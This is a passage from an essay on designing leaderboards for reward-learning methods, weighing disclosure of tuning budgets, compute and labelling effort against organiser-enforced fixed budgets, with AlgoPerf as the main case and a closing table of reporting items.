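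Scores at large tuning budgets are a bigger problem, because a small group may not be able to afford 50 trials. It should be allowed to report its scores for one and five trials and leave the rest blank. This could even help the group, since readers could compare its five-trial score with a richer competitor's at the same budget. On an ordinary leaderboard, they would compare it with the competitor's best score from 50 trials.

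Extra reporting also makes more work for operators, because users can query every new column. Zhao and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models, drew thousands of user discussions, many of them about failed evaluations, outdated scores and unclear documentation. It is unclear how much time the extra reporting would take. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal for standard reports, recommends measuring both the effort and how well readers understand the result.

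### Reports that nobody can check

A dishonest contributor can misreport the number of trials. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) similarly notes that someone who fabricated a result can still answer "yes" to every item on a checklist.

In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) tried a stricter process on 36 accepted papers. For each table and figure, authors stated which command would reproduce it, how long that would take and what they could not share. An AI agent then inspected the code and ran what it could, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise.

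Of 133 checks, 85 did not succeed, but 68 of those required nothing from the authors, for example because the experiment would take too long for a conference to repeat or the data were private. The reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and results that did not match the paper. Authors answered all 20 to the reviewers' satisfaction, though in some cases nobody reproduced the full result. The conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved issue, so authors had a strong reason to respond.

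Such an audit can show that a script doesn't produce the published number, but it can't uncover 30 failed runs that a team never mentioned. The best an operator can do is label each figure as "reported", "supported by logs" or "repeated by the operator", and use only repeated figures in the ranking. An honest team could then disclose 200 trials without losing its place to a team that hid its own. Self-reported columns would still help readers, because teams probably omit much of this information only because there is nowhere to put it.

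### New targets and single ranks

Keeping self-reported figures out of the ranking also gives contributors less reason to manipulate them, but contributors can exploit verified columns too. AlgoPerf lets them submit a list of five exact settings instead of a range, and Distributed Shampoo won with such a list. The organisers counted the five trials they ran themselves, but not the work of finding the five settings.

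AlgoPerf's organisers tried to deter entrants from tailoring algorithms to the known tasks by adding altered versions chosen after entries closed. Leaving these versions out of the scoring would have swapped two entries in the ranking and changed little else. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend dropping them because of the cost, but acknowledge that they may have discouraged overfitting. People will use reward-learning methods on tasks the inventors never saw, so a few unannounced tasks seem worth the cost.

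Even an accurate table may have too many columns to read. *The Trust Paradox* describes a systems researcher who did not know what the columns on a leaderboard meant. Many readers who see a dozen unfamiliar quantities will look for the top entry, and the college studies suggest that the order matters more than the data beside it.

The designers could therefore let readers enter their limits before they see any ranking. In the example, a reader who enters 200 GPU-hours and 20 hours of labelling would see Y first and would not see X, which needs 56 hours of labelling. For readers who skip this step, the page could show three short rankings, for one, five and 50 trials, without naming an overall winner. Both designs still give readers a simple order to follow, and it fits their situation better. Dynaboard shows that the software is feasible, but it is unclear whether readers would use the controls.

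### Disclosure or a fixed budget

An organiser can set and enforce a spending limit instead of asking contributors what they spent. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022), which is about search engines, describes three ways to rank entries when cost matters: fixing the cost and ranking by accuracy, fixing the accuracy and ranking by cost, or combining the two with weights. AlgoPerf fixes the accuracy and ranks by time, with a cap on the number of trials.

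A fixed budget is useful mainly because the organiser knows how many trials took place. For reward learning, an organiser could also prevent tuning on the true reward during the official search, whereas disclosure can only reveal it. Contributors would submit their code, a range for each hyperparameter and a rule for picking the best run, such as one based on state divergence. The organiser would run the search, apply the rule and only then measure the true reward of the chosen policy. AlgoPerf has not tested this design, because its algorithms have access to how close they are to the target.

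A fixed budget has drawbacks too, because the organiser's choice of limit can decide the winner. In the example, X wins at 50 trials and Y wins at five. The choice of target can also change the ranking. In AlgoPerf's 2026 round, making every target 12% easier would have moved one version of Muon from sixth place to first. Readers can see such reversals in a table with scores at several budgets, but not in the results of a competition with a single limit.

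Enforcement also takes a lot of compute. Scoring the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs, or roughly 394,000 GPU-hours, even after the organisers cut the number of trials from 20 to five. They now suggest using three random seeds instead of five, which would reduce the compute by 40%. For a 7B language model that needs 152 GPU-hours per run, five settings with three seeds each would take 2,280 GPU-hours per entry.

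Human feedback is harder to standardise than compute. An organiser can give every entrant the same 5,000 comparisons, but this would handicap methods that choose their own questions. Paying people to answer each method's questions would be fairer, but the organiser would have to pay again for every new entry.

Combining the two approaches takes fewer resources. Every contributor would report the figures that are easy to produce, and the organiser would repeat the search only for the few entries competing for the top places. Most readers look at those entries, and a mistake there does the most damage.

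### What to ask for first

The first five rows of this table are a minimum set that contributors can fill in without new training runs. The remaining rows require reruns, paid judges or new software.

| What to report or provide | Extra cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning signal | One line | Studies show that it changes scores; no test of a column |
| Search ranges and number of trials | A few minutes | Authors claimed to report more after checklists arrived |
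| GPU-hours for the final run and the search | A few minutes with automatic logs | Similar columns exist for finished models; their effect on choices is unclear |
| Number and source of labels, list of hand-written parts | About an hour | Some papers already give both; no test of a column |
| Scores of all trials | Uploading a file | Reanalyses show different winners at different budgets; no study of readers |
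| Search run by the organiser | About 28,000 GPU-hours per external-tuning entry in AlgoPerf | AlgoPerf has done it for training algorithms, not for reward learning |
| Downstream performance of a reward model | One or more PPO runs per entry | RewardBench 2's researchers did it for 17 reward models |
| Human judgement of the policies | About $870 per agent in BASALT | BASALT has done it, without recording the entrants' own hours |
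| Rankings that readers can adjust | Software and upkeep | Dynaboard built them; no study of readers |

The minimum set excludes hours of labelling and engineering because few teams record them and nobody can check them. A team that keeps a timesheet from the start of a project could report them easily, but a team without one would have to guess afterwards. Until more teams keep such records, reporting broad ranges such as "under 10 hours", "10 to 100" and "over 100" would be more honest than reporting exact figures.

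Testing reward models with best-of-16 sampling first takes less work than starting with PPO, because an operator can generate and grade 16 answers per prompt once, then use each new reward model to select among them. Readers who want to train a policy still need the PPO result.

If an operator could add only one item, the tuning signal would be a good choice. It takes a few words to report, and readers can often check it in the code. It also affects whether someone without a reward function can expect to get close to the published score.
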